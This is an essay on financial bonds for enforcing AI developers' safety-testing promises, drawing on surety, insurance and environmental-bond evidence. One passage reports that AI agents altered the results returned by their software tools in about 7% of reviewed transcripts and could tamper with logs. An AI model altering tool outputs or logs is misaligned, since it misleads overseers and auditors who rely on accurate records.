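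Suppose that outsiders' trust, in the form of contracts or lighter scrutiny, is worth $150 million a year to any developer that posts an $870 million bond. An honest developer, which would have given its evaluators the full 20 days anyway, expects to lose 5% of the bond to capital costs and 2% to wrongful forfeiture, or about $61 million, so it posts the bond. A developer that means to cut the evaluation short expects to lose 5% to capital costs and 25% to forfeiture, or about $261 million. If it posts the bond and keeps its promise, it loses the same $61 million as the honest developer and forgoes the $200 million it would have gained by cutting the evaluation short, which also totals about $261 million. Both totals exceed the $150 million that trust is worth, so it does better by not posting, and outsiders can tell the two developers apart.

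The bond does not always separate them:

- If trust were worth more than $261 million, both developers would post. The less honest one would then have no reason to break its promise, so outsiders could rely on the promise without knowing which company was which.
- If customers refused to deal with any developer that had no bond, the less honest one could no longer earn its $200 million by staying out. It would post too. In Raub's model, where refusing to post means losing the other party's trust, a hostage reveals the reliable player only if posting it costs that player less.
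- If capital cost a small but honest company 20% a year, it would expect to pay about $191 million for $150 million worth of trust. It would stay out, and outsiders might wrongly take it for a cheat.
- If the law made every developer post a bond, having one would reveal nothing about the company. The bond could still deter.

A bond that is too small is more dangerous. With a $50 million bond, a developer that planned to break its promise would expect to forfeit only $15 million and gain $200 million. If the public did not realise this, the developer could enjoy the benefits of being trusted and break the promise anyway.

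An honest developer will accept a bond only up to a certain size. In Raub's model, this limit exists only because the hostage can be lost without any wrongdoing, a risk represented here by w. If trust is worth $150 million and total costs are 7% of the bond, an honest developer would accept a bond of up to about $2.1 billion, well above the $870 million needed for deterrence. If the adjudicator wrongly forfeited one honest bond in ten, however, deterrence would require $1.33 billion, and an honest developer would accept no more than $1 billion. No voluntary bond could then both attract honest developers and deter a $200 million breach.

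### Why not simply fine a rich company?

A fine deters through the same inequality as a bond. If California could impose an $870 million penalty for the breach, with the same chances of proof and error, the penalty would deter the developer equally well. It would also save an honest company the bond's capital cost of $43.5 million a year. Anyone proposing a bond for a solvent developer therefore has to explain what setting the money aside in advance achieves.

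A bond can deter better than a fine or a lawsuit partly because the money is certain to be collected, though this advantage is modest for the largest companies. *Death of Liability* compares the liability system to a poker game in which players can win just as much while keeping most of their chips out of the pot. A developer could similarly put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, or it could run out of money before a case ended. A bond would keep some of the developer's money available for payment in either case.

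Speed matters for a related reason, because a company that is contesting a fine can keep using the money. Suppose that the state collects nine out of ten fines it has won, that collection takes three years, and that the company discounts future payments at 10% a year. The company would then count a fine at about 68% of its face value, so the fine would have to be about $1.29 billion to match an $870 million cash bond. A legislature could make up for this disadvantage by raising the fine by about half. A bond also wouldn't help much if the developer could keep the dispute in court for years and reclaim its money with interest.

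The gap between a bond and California's existing fine is far wider. Even the $100 million bond used earlier to illustrate a payout would make a breach $23 million less attractive, compared with less than $250,000 for the $1 million fine. That bond would still be too small in this example, because the gain from a breach is twice the bond's value and a developer could profit even if it was certain to be caught.

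The case for bonds is stronger where no law applies. California can already penalise a large developer for departing from its own safety framework, so the law covers some voluntary promises. But the White House commitments have no stated means of enforcement, and a company can keep its more demanding promises in a document that the California law does not cover, as Anthropic's critics say it has done. A developer could attach a bond to any of these promises without waiting for a legislature, but it would have to want to. No such bond is known, perhaps because developers do not expect to gain enough trust to justify the cost, or because no customer or government has asked for one.

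A voluntary bond can also distinguish companies that post one from those that don't, whereas all of them face the same threat of a fine. That advantage disappears if the law requires every company to post a bond. The argument for requiring one from a rich developer is therefore that payment is faster and more certain, and a legislature willing to require an $870 million bond could probably impose a fine of that size instead. The argument for a voluntary bond is stronger, provided that someone will reward the company for posting it.

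### When forfeiture becomes a price

The bond may not deter a breach if the estimate of G is wrong, and G can change suddenly. Suppose a rival is about to release a better model, so releasing three weeks early is now worth $2 billion to the developer. The developer could dismiss its evaluators, admit the breach, forfeit the whole $870 million and still come out $1.13 billion ahead. Such situations may be common in AI because, as Friedman describes, the first company to market may win a disproportionate share of customers and easier access to capital, and no company can trust the others to hold back.

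This bond's size reflects the developer's gain, and the people exposed to an undertested model receive no compensation for the risk. A company's willingness to pay $870 million therefore shows only that the breach was profitable. In ordinary commerce, by contrast, letting someone break a contract and pay for the damage can be sensible because the other side ends up no worse off.

The bond could also change how people inside the company think about the promise. Dickens and colleagues argue that demanding bonds from workers can signal distrust, and that people sometimes refuse to do under threat what they would have done if asked. They cite Richard Titmuss's work on blood donation, where relying partly on payment undermined people's moral reasons for giving. Similarly, an AI developer's staff might have protected the evaluators' 20 days because they thought testing was important, then find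 executives treating those days as something the company could buy back. The evidence concerns workers and donors, so it is only an analogy for companies, but it is a reason to keep other consequences in place after the bond is forfeited. The terms could require the developer to replace the bond before its next release and to complete the missing evaluation. Statutory fines would still apply.

How much of the bond the developer loses should also depend on the size of the breach. If the developer lost the whole bond for giving 19 days instead of 20, it would forfeit no more by giving none. Dickens and colleagues attribute this point to George Stigler: if a thief faces execution for taking $10, he might as well take $10,000. They suggest forfeiting a fraction of the bond according to the seriousness of the offence. Spreading $870 million evenly over the 15 missing days gives a forfeit of $58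 million a day. If each day cut saved the developer an equal share of the $200 million, and shorter breaches were as easy to prove as longer ones, that rate would deter cuts of any length.

A similar problem arises if one bond covers several promises. A developer that had lost the whole bond for shortening an evaluation would have no more bond money to lose by misreporting the results. Either each promise needs its own share of the bond, large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it, or the developer has to top up the bond after every forfeiture.

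### Too large for some developers, too small for a disaster

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) drew on research about workers to identify three limits on bonds for environmental damage: abuse by the parties, legal restrictions, and liquidity constraints (a shortage of ready money). Dickens and colleagues had thought liquidity constraints too weak to explain why employers rarely demand even small bonds, since most workers have some savings.

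Whether a bond shuts out smaller AI developers depends on how the rules set the amount. A bond of $870 million is about 4% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 174% for one that only just meets California's $500 million threshold for large developers. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such financial requirements can wrongly shut out parties with few assets. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000, because an accident is unlikely. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could have paid the expected losses.

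A bond tied to each company's own gain would exclude fewer small developers. If the smaller developer's gain from an early release were proportional to its revenue, G would be $5 million and the bond about $22 million. That assumption is doubtful, though, because a young company whose next funding round depends on one release may have far more to gain from cutting corners than its revenue suggests. Such companies would also find a large bond hardest to post.

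Even the largest of these bonds is far smaller than the harms that worry people most. An $870 million payment would cover about 0.7% of the estimated damage from Hurricane Katrina and about 0.005% of the pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States. Nobody could set aside that much, so a bond cannot compensate for a catastrophe.

Friedman and Weil propose other ways to make developers take such harms into account. Under Friedman's scheme, if a company caused a catastrophe it could not pay for, the rest of the industry would cover the remainder, with riskier companies paying more. This would give each company a reason to watch the others. Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses, in which an AI system did limited harm but could easily have caused a disaster. This works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that punitive damages could account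 for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only 10 times if there are 10.

A developer that posts a bond on its testing promises can lose money for shortening an evaluation, even if the model never causes harm or a near miss. The bond helps prevent a catastrophe only to the extent that the promised testing would have found the danger and the developer would have acted on it. A developer that gave its evaluators all 20 promised days, reported their findings accurately and released a dangerous model anyway would get its full bond back.

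## Who would put up the money, and who would really lose it?

The developer would normally lose the money whether it posted cash, obtained a bank's letter of credit or bought a surety bond. A bank or surety that pays first can collect from the developer, so it bears the loss only if the developer cannot repay. With insurance or a catastrophe bond, the insurer or the investors bear the loss, and the developer pays for the protection whether or not it keeps its promises. Those arrangements would deter a false safety claim only if the price rose when the developer became less honest, and outsiders usually cannot see a change in its honesty.

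### Four ways to secure the same promise

The simplest arrangement is escrow, in which a neutral holder keeps the developer's cash and follows the adjudicator's decision. With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay when someone presents specified documents, such as a signed finding that evaluators had fewer than 20 working days. The bank checks the documents but doesn't examine the underlying dispute, and it collects from the developer after paying. A surety tends to be slower because it usually investigates before it pays and can raise any defence the developer could have raised. A company's own guarantee, which some mining companies have used for their clean-up duties, is backed only by the company's general assets.

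The table compares the four for the $870 million bond that deters a breach in the running example. The cost of cash is the 5% return the developer gives up, as before. The bank's fee is an assumed 1% a year. The surety's fee is the 1 to 3% of the contract price that building contractors typically pay, treated here as a yearly charge.

| Instrument | Who holds the money | Who pays first | Who bears the final loss | Yearly cost | If the developer goes bankrupt |
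|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in escrow | A neutral holder | The holder, with the developer's cash | The developer | $43.5 million | The cash remains; creditors can usually reach only what is due back to the developer |
| Letter of credit | The developer, unless the bank wants collateral | The bank | The developer, or the bank if the developer cannot repay | $8.7 million | The bank still pays |
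| Surety bond | The developer, unless the surety wants collateral | The surety | The developer, or the surety if the developer cannot repay | $8.7–26.1 million | The surety still pays |
| Own guarantee | The developer | The developer | The developer, or the bond's beneficiaries if it cannot pay | Almost nothing | The claim competes with other unsecured debts |

Honest developers would post larger bonds if posting them cost less. If an adjudicator wrongly forfeits one in ten honest developers' bonds, a bond must be $1.33 billion to deter dishonest developers, which is more than an honest developer would post in cash. If a letter of credit cut the yearly cost of posting the bond from 5% to 1%, an honest developer would accept a bond of up to about $1.36 billion, just above the amount needed.

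The saving could disappear, though, if a bank that had never guaranteed a safety claim demanded the full amount in cash as collateral. The developer would then pay a fee on top of its cost of capital. Even without collateral, a letter of credit reduces how much the company can borrow.

An unsecured guarantee costs little because it gives little protection if the developer becomes insolvent. In an American liquidation, a claim under the guarantee could rank below ordinary debts, because the Bankruptcy Code ranks penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss below the claims of general creditors. A rich developer's guarantee may still be worth having, because it could commit the company by contract to pay far more than a California fine.

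### How a surety bond works

A surety bond has three parties. On a building project, the contractor is the principal, the owner is the obligee, and the surety guarantees the contractor's work to the owner. Fullerton Law's *Performance Payment Bonds* explains that the contractor finds the surety and pays the premium, and that if the contractor defaults, the owner can claim against either of them. The contractor also signs an indemnity agreement to repay whatever the surety pays out. Sureties often ask the owners of small contracting firms to sign as well. A surety for an AI developer could ask the parent company to sign, so that the developer could not avoid repayment by putting the project in a subsidiary with few assets.

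Because of the indemnity agreement, a surety chooses its customers more like a lender than an insurer. A fire insurer expects some of its customers' houses to burn down and sets its premiums to cover the losses. A surety tries to accept only companies that will either do the work or be able to repay the surety, and its premium is largely a charge for the use of its credit.

The right to repayment also determines whether a bond can cover deliberate conduct. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists randomness first among six tests of whether a risk is insurable, and a developer's decision to cut an evaluation from 20 days to five is not random. An insurer that covered the forfeit would be paying for its customer's choice, but a surety can guarantee against that choice because the customer must repay the surety.

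The Miller Act of 1935 requires surety bonds on most federal construction projects. The Public Contracting Institute (2023) put the threshold at $150,000, with alternative payment protections for contracts between $35,000 and that amount. Contractors post two bonds, each generally for the full contract price, according to Axcess Surety's *The Miller Act*. The performance bond protects the government if the contractor fails to finish, and the payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers. On a private project, subcontractors and suppliers could secure unpaid bills with a lien, a legal claim on the building, but the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Miller Act* notes that a lien cannot attach to government property.

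Two features of the system would also work well for AI developers' bonds. Subcontractors can sue on a payment bond they never signed, and a developer's bond could let whoever proves a breach claim a bounty in the same way. PolicyRisk notes that the US Treasury also approves the sureties and publishes the largest bond each may write. A similar list would keep a developer from choosing a surety that could not pay.

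Other features of construction bonds would not carry over to AI. If a contractor abandons a $50 million courthouse, the surety arranges for someone to finish the building or pays the extra cost of finishing it, up to the bond's limit. It does not pay the government the full $50 million. A surety cannot supply 15 days of pre-release testing after a model has been released, so an AI bond would have to specify in advance the amount to be forfeited. A shortened evaluation may also never be detected, whereas the government can see that a courthouse is unfinished.

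Suretyship is a profitable business with few claims. American sureties collected roughly $11 billion in premiums in 2024, judging by the sales and market share in Merchants Bonding's *2025 Annual Report*. Losses were 20.5% of premiums in the first nine months of 2025, down from 24.9% a year earlier, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026). Trade association figures that Merchants Bonding reprints are lower, between 10.8% and 17.8% from 2021 to 2024, so the two series do not quite match. Expenses have historically taken about half of premiums. The industry's net profit margin in 2024 was 45.6%, its highest in a decade.

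Sureties thus spend more than twice as much on commissions, checks on customers and other running costs as they lose on defaults. That spending is worthwhile in construction, where they can study a contractor's finished projects and accounts. They have no such record for AI developers' safety claims, so the construction loss figures are a poor guide to what a first AI bond would cost.

### Would a surety care whether the developer was honest?

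A surety might guarantee a rich developer without looking closely at its honesty. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an honest developer has a 2% chance of losing its $870 million bond and a dishonest one has a 25% chance. Suppose also that either has a 2% chance of being unable to repay the surety, which would then recover 40% of what it had paid out. The surety's expected loss is about $0.2 million on the honest developer and $2.6 million on the dishonest one, so it could make money on both by charging a 1% premium, or $8.7 million. The bond would still deter dishonesty, because the developer would have to repay the surety, but the surety's willingness to issue it would mainly suggest that the developer had money.

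The surety would have more reason to investigate if being exposed as dishonest could ruin the developer. If a scandal drove away customers and investors and raised the chance of non-repayment to 20%, the surety's expected loss on the dishonest developer would be about $26 million, three times the premium. A surety would probably investigate young companies that depend on their next funding round most closely.

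What it would inspect depends on the claims the bond covers. For the promise of 20 days and the statement in the system card, it would probably want:

- the evaluators' contracts and booked dates, set against the planned release date;
- the names of the people who can overrule the safety team, and a record of when they have done so;
- the evidence behind each factual statement in the system card, and the name of whoever approved it;
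- the developer's history of keeping, breaking and rewriting earlier promises;
- the company's cash, debts and funding needs.

Part of this list resembles the advice Trout, Koyejo and colleagues give insurers of businesses that use AI agents in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). They suggest asking who manages AI risk, what powers those managers have and what their track record is, and examining logs of tests and incidents. They note that good records let a claims adjuster compare what a customer did with what it said it would do. Assessing a claim on a safety commitment bond would consist almost entirely of that comparison.

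Asking the developer would not be enough. According to Trout and colleagues, customers often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, through misunderstanding or deliberate misrepresentation. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot tell whether their customers have the controls they claim to have.

A surety could avoid some of this by collecting access records from the evaluators. It would have more trouble with logs from the developer's own systems, which AI agents as well as people may alter. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that agents had altered the results returned by their software tools in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. A surety would want copies of the logs stored where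 neither the developer's staff nor its models could change them.

The size of the bond is another obstacle. According to Trout and colleagues, stand-alone AI insurance policies currently offer limits of up to $50 million, about a seventeenth of an $870 million bond. Surety is a separate and larger market, and several sureties could share one bond. But if a developer forfeited $870 million and could not repay the sureties any of it, their loss would be more than a third of the American surety industry's annual losses.

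Small developers might be unable to find a surety. The federal government already helps small contractors in this position by covering up to 90% of a surety's losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program*. A similar programme for AI would help more small developers get bonds, but a surety that bore only a tenth of the loss would have less reason to check the evaluation schedule.

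### When investors put up the money

Two proposals for AI would raise the money from investors. One is the catastrophe bond that Reti and Weil propose in AI Frontiers, modeled on bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put $350 million to $500 million into a separate legal entity, which would keep the money in safe assets and pay for the damage if a defined disaster occurred. Five developers would each pay about $10 million a year for the protection.

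Developers would pay investors 10 to 14% of the invested money each year. Reti and Weil assume an expected yearly loss of 2% and add four to six times that amount to compensate investors for a risk that nobody can estimate well. Possible triggers include court awards, measurable technical events and total losses across the industry.

The developer that gave its evaluators five days would trigger none of these if its model proved harmless. If a disaster followed, the investors would lose their money, and the developer would lose only its annual payments. To give developers a stronger incentive to be safe, Reti and Weil propose a surcharge for companies whose safety practices score poorly on an independent Catastrophic Risk Index. But a surcharge that doubled a developer's payment would cost it another $10 million a year, a twentieth of the $200 million it gains by releasing early.

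A bigger surcharge could restore the penalty if it matched the increase in investors' expected loss. Suppose investors put up the whole $870 million forfeit on a safety claim. At the same odds as before, cutting the evaluation short would raise their expected loss by $200 million. If the developer had to pay them that much more, the developer would gain nothing from the breach. But to charge that much, investors would have to know about the shortened evaluation when they set the price, and anyone who knew could report the breach and collect the bounty. Investors could charge more at the next renewal, after someone had exposed the breach, but that would restore the penalty only if the increases were large and the developer still needed the investors.

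Trout and colleagues object more broadly that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before selling the bond. They also note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, partly because investors have to put up the full amount in advance.

A variant called AI risk bonds would let each developer define its own trigger, a bad outcome from an AI system behaving in ways the developer did not intend. Investors' money would again sit in escrow and compensate victims if that outcome occurred. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would accept a lower return from companies they considered safer. The main argument for letting developers choose the trigger is that they can describe risks no regulator has thought of.

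The scheme relies on investors to discourage weak triggers by demanding a higher return. They might do so if a trigger were vaguely worded, since they could not tell when they would lose their money. But they should accept a lower return if the trigger were narrow, because they lose money only when it fires, and a narrow trigger would almost never fire. The cheapest bond for a developer to issue could therefore be one that covered hardly anything. As with catastrophe bonds, a harmful outcome would trigger the payout, so nobody would lose money over a misreported test that led to no harm.

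### When the operator puts up its own money

Some recent proposals leave the loss with the company that runs the AI. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent vote with a special currency on whether it may keep running. The company deploying the agent places a bond in escrow. If the agent causes harm while authorised to run, and the finding of harm survives any challenge, the company loses the bond to the people harmed. The paper calls the bond "burned", although the money is paid out rather than destroyed.

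Their bond also caps what the company can owe at the amount of the bond, as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits. The cap is meant to persuade companies to join. A bond on a safety claim should not include such a cap. Otherwise a developer could forfeit $870 million for shortening an evaluation and then use that payment to avoid compensating people whom the undertested model had injured.

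Chandra and colleagues separate facts that hardware can certify, such as which model ran and how much computing power it used, from the judgment that someone suffered harm, which needs an audit or something like a court. They recommend relying on certified facts wherever possible, and a trigger that counts days of access fits that advice fairly well. The rest of their scheme would suit a frontier developer badly because it excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, and they consider general-purpose chatbots a poor fit for it.

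*Holding Agents Accountable* comes closer to a simple forfeitable bond. The provider of an AI agent keeps a reserve in escrow, and software pays out a specified amount once someone has verified that the agent misbehaved. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares its scheme to construction performance bonds. The scheme holds the agent's fee in escrow until the job passes an evaluation. For jobs that handle a customer's funds, the provider posts collateral and the customer can buy extra cover from an underwriter. Both proposals concern what an agent does for or to its users. A developer could use the same kind of escrow to back claims about its testing, but the payout would need a different trigger.

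### Would insurers charge dishonest developers more?

The history of cyber insurance gives reason to doubt that they would. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward them with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this largely failed. Incidents often went unreported, attackers changed their methods, and inspecting a large company's network was expensive. Most insurers instead set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security paid about the same as before. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers.

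Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way, because AI systems are at least as hard to inspect and they change even faster. They conclude that governments should require tests, audits and incident reports directly instead of waiting for insurers to demand them.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026) replies that even crude prices do some good, because premiums based on size still rise as a company deploys more AI, which discourages excessive risk-taking. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and require particular protections. Insurers have priced a new danger with little data before. They estimated the rate of serious nuclear accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, much closer to the true rate than a government estimate of one in 20,000. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence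 Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, though he completed the underlying research before joining.

Trout and colleagues add that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Those figures count against the claim that precautions never affect the price. Their evidence on active monitoring is weaker. They credit it for the much lower losses of the top quarter of cyber insurers, but the top quarter in their chart is the insurers with the lowest losses, so the chart would show a gap whatever the cause.

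The reply is more convincing about accidents than about honesty. A premium that rises with the amount of AI deployed doesn't change if the developer gives outside evaluators five days instead of 20. Inspection also tells an insurer less about a developer than about a nuclear reactor, which will be much the same next month, because the developer can decide to cut an evaluation short the day after the insurer sets its price. And a 25% discount on a $10 million premium saves the developer $2.5 million, far less than the $200 million it earns by breaking the promise.

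A bond meant to punish a false claim therefore has to prevent the developer from passing on the loss. Its terms would have to forbid outside insurance for the forfeit. They would also have to forbid the surety from waiving its right to repayment, since a surety that did so for a higher premium would in effect be an insurer. The surety would also have to be independent of the developer. Trout notes that large companies, including Google and Microsoft, already insure themselves through subsidiaries. A bond from a developer's own subsidiary would be little better than the developer's unsecured guarantee.

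With those terms in place, the loss would fall on the developer's shareholders. The executives who approved the early release might have collected their bonuses and left by the time anyone proved the breach. A surety could ask them to sign the indemnity agreement too, as it might ask the owner of a small building firm. That would make them personally liable, but their wealth would cover only a small part of $870 million.

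## What have environmental bonds achieved, and where have they failed?

Bonds on oil wells have worked best with small companies that might otherwise have gone bankrupt and left the clean-up to the public. After Texas began requiring a bond from every oil and gas operator in 2002, the number of wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. Bonds on mines, wells and logging have failed mostly where regulators set them far below the cost of the clean-up or accepted a company's own promise to pay. An AI developer's bond could fail in the same ways, and it would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can see an unplugged well, while a false statement about a safety test may do no visible damage.

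### A deposit set at the worst plausible damage

An ordinary mine bond covers a known job, such as filling in a pit and replanting the land, while an environmental assurance bond covers damage that nobody can yet predict. Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, designed an assurance bond for activities with no track record. It was meant to prevent surprises like thalidomide, the sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects.

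Perrings divides the possible damage into two parts. When people have done an activity before, a regulator can use past results to work out the odds of each outcome and calculate the average damage. When the activity is new, there are no known odds, so the regulator uses the worst outcome that people would find believable. A nuclear meltdown could count even if nobody could say how likely it was. The bond rises with the sum of the two parts, and the regulator revises it as knowledge grows.

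Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, turned this into a fuller scheme. A company pays directly for the damage it is known to cause. It also deposits an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might cause in future, and the money earns interest in escrow. The company gets the deposit back, with part of the interest, only if it proves that the damage has not happened or will not happen. If the damage does happen, the money pays for repairs and compensates the people harmed.

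The bond reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a regulator or a victim must show that a company caused harm, and the company pays nothing while the evidence is unclear. Under the bond, the company's money stays locked up until the evidence is clear. A deposit on a glass bottle works the same way, since the buyer pays in advance for littering and gets the money back by returning the bottle.

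The bond also gives the company a reason to study its own risks. Suppose a chemical company has to post $100 million and could earn 5% on that money elsewhere, so the bond costs it $5 million a year. If a $1 million study showed that the worst case was only $60 million, and the bond were lowered to match, the company would save $2 million a year. In Perrings's model, a company keeps spending on research until an extra dollar of research would reduce the bond's expected cost by only a dollar.

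A large enough bond can delay a launch. If the same company expected its product to earn $4 million a year before paying for the bond, it could not afford a bond above $80 million. Above that, it would have to do more research or give up. Meanwhile, the regulator could spend the interest on its own research.

Perrings acknowledges that company-funded research tends to play down environmental costs, which is a serious weakness. The company in the example would save the same $2 million a year whether the worst case really was $60 million or it had designed the study to produce that figure. A frontier developer would face the same temptation if its bond shrank with every reassuring test result, since it could get such results by testing badly.

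### A bond for nanotechnology

Two American law professors proposed environmental bonds for a new technology while its dangers were still unclear. One of them, Albert Lin, proposed a plan in 2007 for any company selling products that contain free nanomaterials, which are engineered particles small enough to behave in unfamiliar ways. Each company would post a bond every year to cover the damage its operations might cause, and the Environmental Protection Agency would set the amount, according to Technology Law Source's summary of the plan, *Size Matters* (2007). Lin rejected a partly government-funded scheme like the one for American nuclear plants because it would shift costs from the industry to the government and potential victims.

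Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, made the broader case for bonds by considering how to regulate nanoparticles. Regulators could weigh the costs and benefits of each use, but nobody had reliable numbers, and Kysar expected this approach to let some harmful products through. Banning the particles until someone had proved them safe would block harmless products too. A bond would let companies go ahead while making them carry the financial risk. Kysar also thought a bond suits uncertainty better than a tax, because a regulator can refund part of a bond if the danger turns out to be smaller, whereas a company never gets back what it overpaid in tax.

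Kysar leaves open how plausible a worst case must be before a company has to cover it, and what evidence would justify a refund. If harm might take decades to appear, a surety might charge more, demand collateral or refuse to issue the bond. Kysar thinks even this reluctance could be useful, because a surety might insist that the company study the danger first. Supporters of a precautionary approach could add that perhaps a company should not sell a product yet if nobody will guarantee it at a price the company can afford.

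That argument is less persuasive for frontier AI. A surety might refuse to back a bond simply because it had never guaranteed anything similar. The worst plausible outcome would also be so costly that requiring a bond to cover it would amount to a ban, eliminating Kysar's middle course between permission and prohibition. If regulators took the coronavirus pandemic's estimated $16 trillion cost to the United States as the worst case, a 1% annual fee on the bond would be $160 billion, eight times the annual revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion. This is one reason to base an AI bond on the developer's gain from a breach instead.

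### Thirty-six people run an imaginary company

*An experimental analysis of the effectiveness of an environmental assurance bonding system* (Cornwell and Costanza, 1994) tested assurance bonds with a computer game. Each player managed a company for 60 simulated years, choosing how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste. At first, the company paid for environmental damage after causing it, and the size of the bill depended partly on chance. At some point between years 20 and 40, the game switched to an assurance bond. The company then paid a deposit, and the game deducted the cost of any later damage from it.

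Thirty-six people played 101 games. The players included staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, which partly funded the work, and students and academics in Maryland and Stockholm. The researchers told them to maximise profits but said they might also want to think about the environment. The players generated more than four times as much waste per unit of profit without the bond as with it.

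The fourfold difference probably exaggerates the bond's effect. The bond came second in every game, so players had at least 20 simulated years of practice before they reached it. Practice mattered, because scores also rose from one game to the next. The game also paused at the switch to show an information screen, which Cornwell and Costanza note gave players a chance to rethink their strategy. Nobody played with the bond first, or had a similar pause without a bond.

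The game's rules also favoured the bond. When the researchers ran the game 33 times with no player, profit averaged 9.7 units per unit of waste with the bond and 4.6 without. Interest accounted for part of the difference. In the first year of the bond, a company could earn back up to 7 units by avoiding waste, but it received another 28 units in interest however much it polluted.

Cornwell and Costanza tried to correct for this by subtracting the unplayed scores from the players' scores, but subtraction does not remove an advantage that multiplies the score. A player who beat the unplayed game by 50% in both phases would have an adjusted score of about 4.9 with the bond and 2.3 without, and would appear to have done twice as well under the bond. The study's fitted lines imply that the players' scores before the correction were about 19 with the bond and 7 without. Players therefore roughly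 doubled the unplayed score with the bond and beat it by about half without. They still did better with the bond, but by much less than the adjusted scores imply.

The researchers expected the bond to help most when the cost of pollution was most uncertain, but they found no significant sign of this. Players never learned how uncertain the costs were, so they may have had no way to respond to the uncertainty. The experiment gives some reason to think that paying in advance changes behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how companies deal with unknown risks, which was Perrings's main concern.

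### Texas requires every driller to post a bond

The best evidence on real companies comes from *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019). An oil company has to plug its wells when they stop producing, or they may leak methane and pollute groundwater. A company that goes bankrupt first can leave its wells "orphaned", with no solvent owner to pay for the work. Texas passed a law in 2001 to make it harder for companies to leave orphaned wells. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), the price a driller paid for its cover depended on its safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

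Texas phased in the rule in a way that came close to an experiment. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, assigns each company a month to renew its yearly licence. From March 2002, each company had to have a bond when its renewal month came. Because companies had not chosen their months, Boomhower could compare those that already had bonds with those that did not yet need them.

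Many small companies left the industry instead. The table shows the estimated percentage of companies that left each year, taken from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. The years run from March to February, so the bond requirement began during the year labelled 2002.

| Company size | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
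| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All companies | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The smallest companies had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year. Small companies that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas after they became bonded, and Boomhower found no measurable drop in production at licence renewals in the years before and after. Companies also handed over more leases than usual shortly before their bonds were due. Most of the production that small companies gave up went to larger ones with better environmental records.

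Environmental results also improved. Before the rule, companies leaving the industry orphaned about 0.08 wells for each lease they had operated, compared with about 0.025 afterwards. Violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%, and the American Economic Association's summary attributes the fall in small drillers' violations partly to the departure of those with the worst records. These before-and-after figures are somewhat weaker evidence than the comparison by renewal month, because other things could have changed at the same time.

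Boyd's 2001 review of American financial assurance rules, including those for bonding, found that they significantly improved deterrence, enforcement and the recovery of clean-up costs, but needed reform.

Texas still had more than 12,000 orphaned wells in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). Bankrupt companies' bonds covered less than 16% of the state's plugging costs in the 2015 fiscal year, according to *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), a report by the campaign group Environment Texas. The bond requirement evidently did much more to discourage abandonment when Texas introduced it than to pay for cleaning up the wells that companies still abandoned. Even a bond too small to cover the clean-up can drive out a company that cannot afford the premium.

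### When forfeiting is cheaper than cleaning up

Regulators have often set bonds so low that companies had little reason to recover them. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) reported that some mining companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the land. At Colorado's Summitville gold mine, cyanide from processing contaminated the water. The clean-up cost more than $150 million, but the bond was about $5 million. The mine's owner and its parent company filed for bankruptcy and left the site to the state. Kysar, who recounts the case, also describes logging in Indonesia, where the government set the bond at a fraction of the cost of replanting, so companies logged the forest and forfeited the money.

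Sometimes regulators didn't require a bond. Kysar cites a 1986 government study of 556 hardrock mines (which produce metals and other minerals, not coal) on federal land in ten states. Regulators had required only one operator to post a bond.

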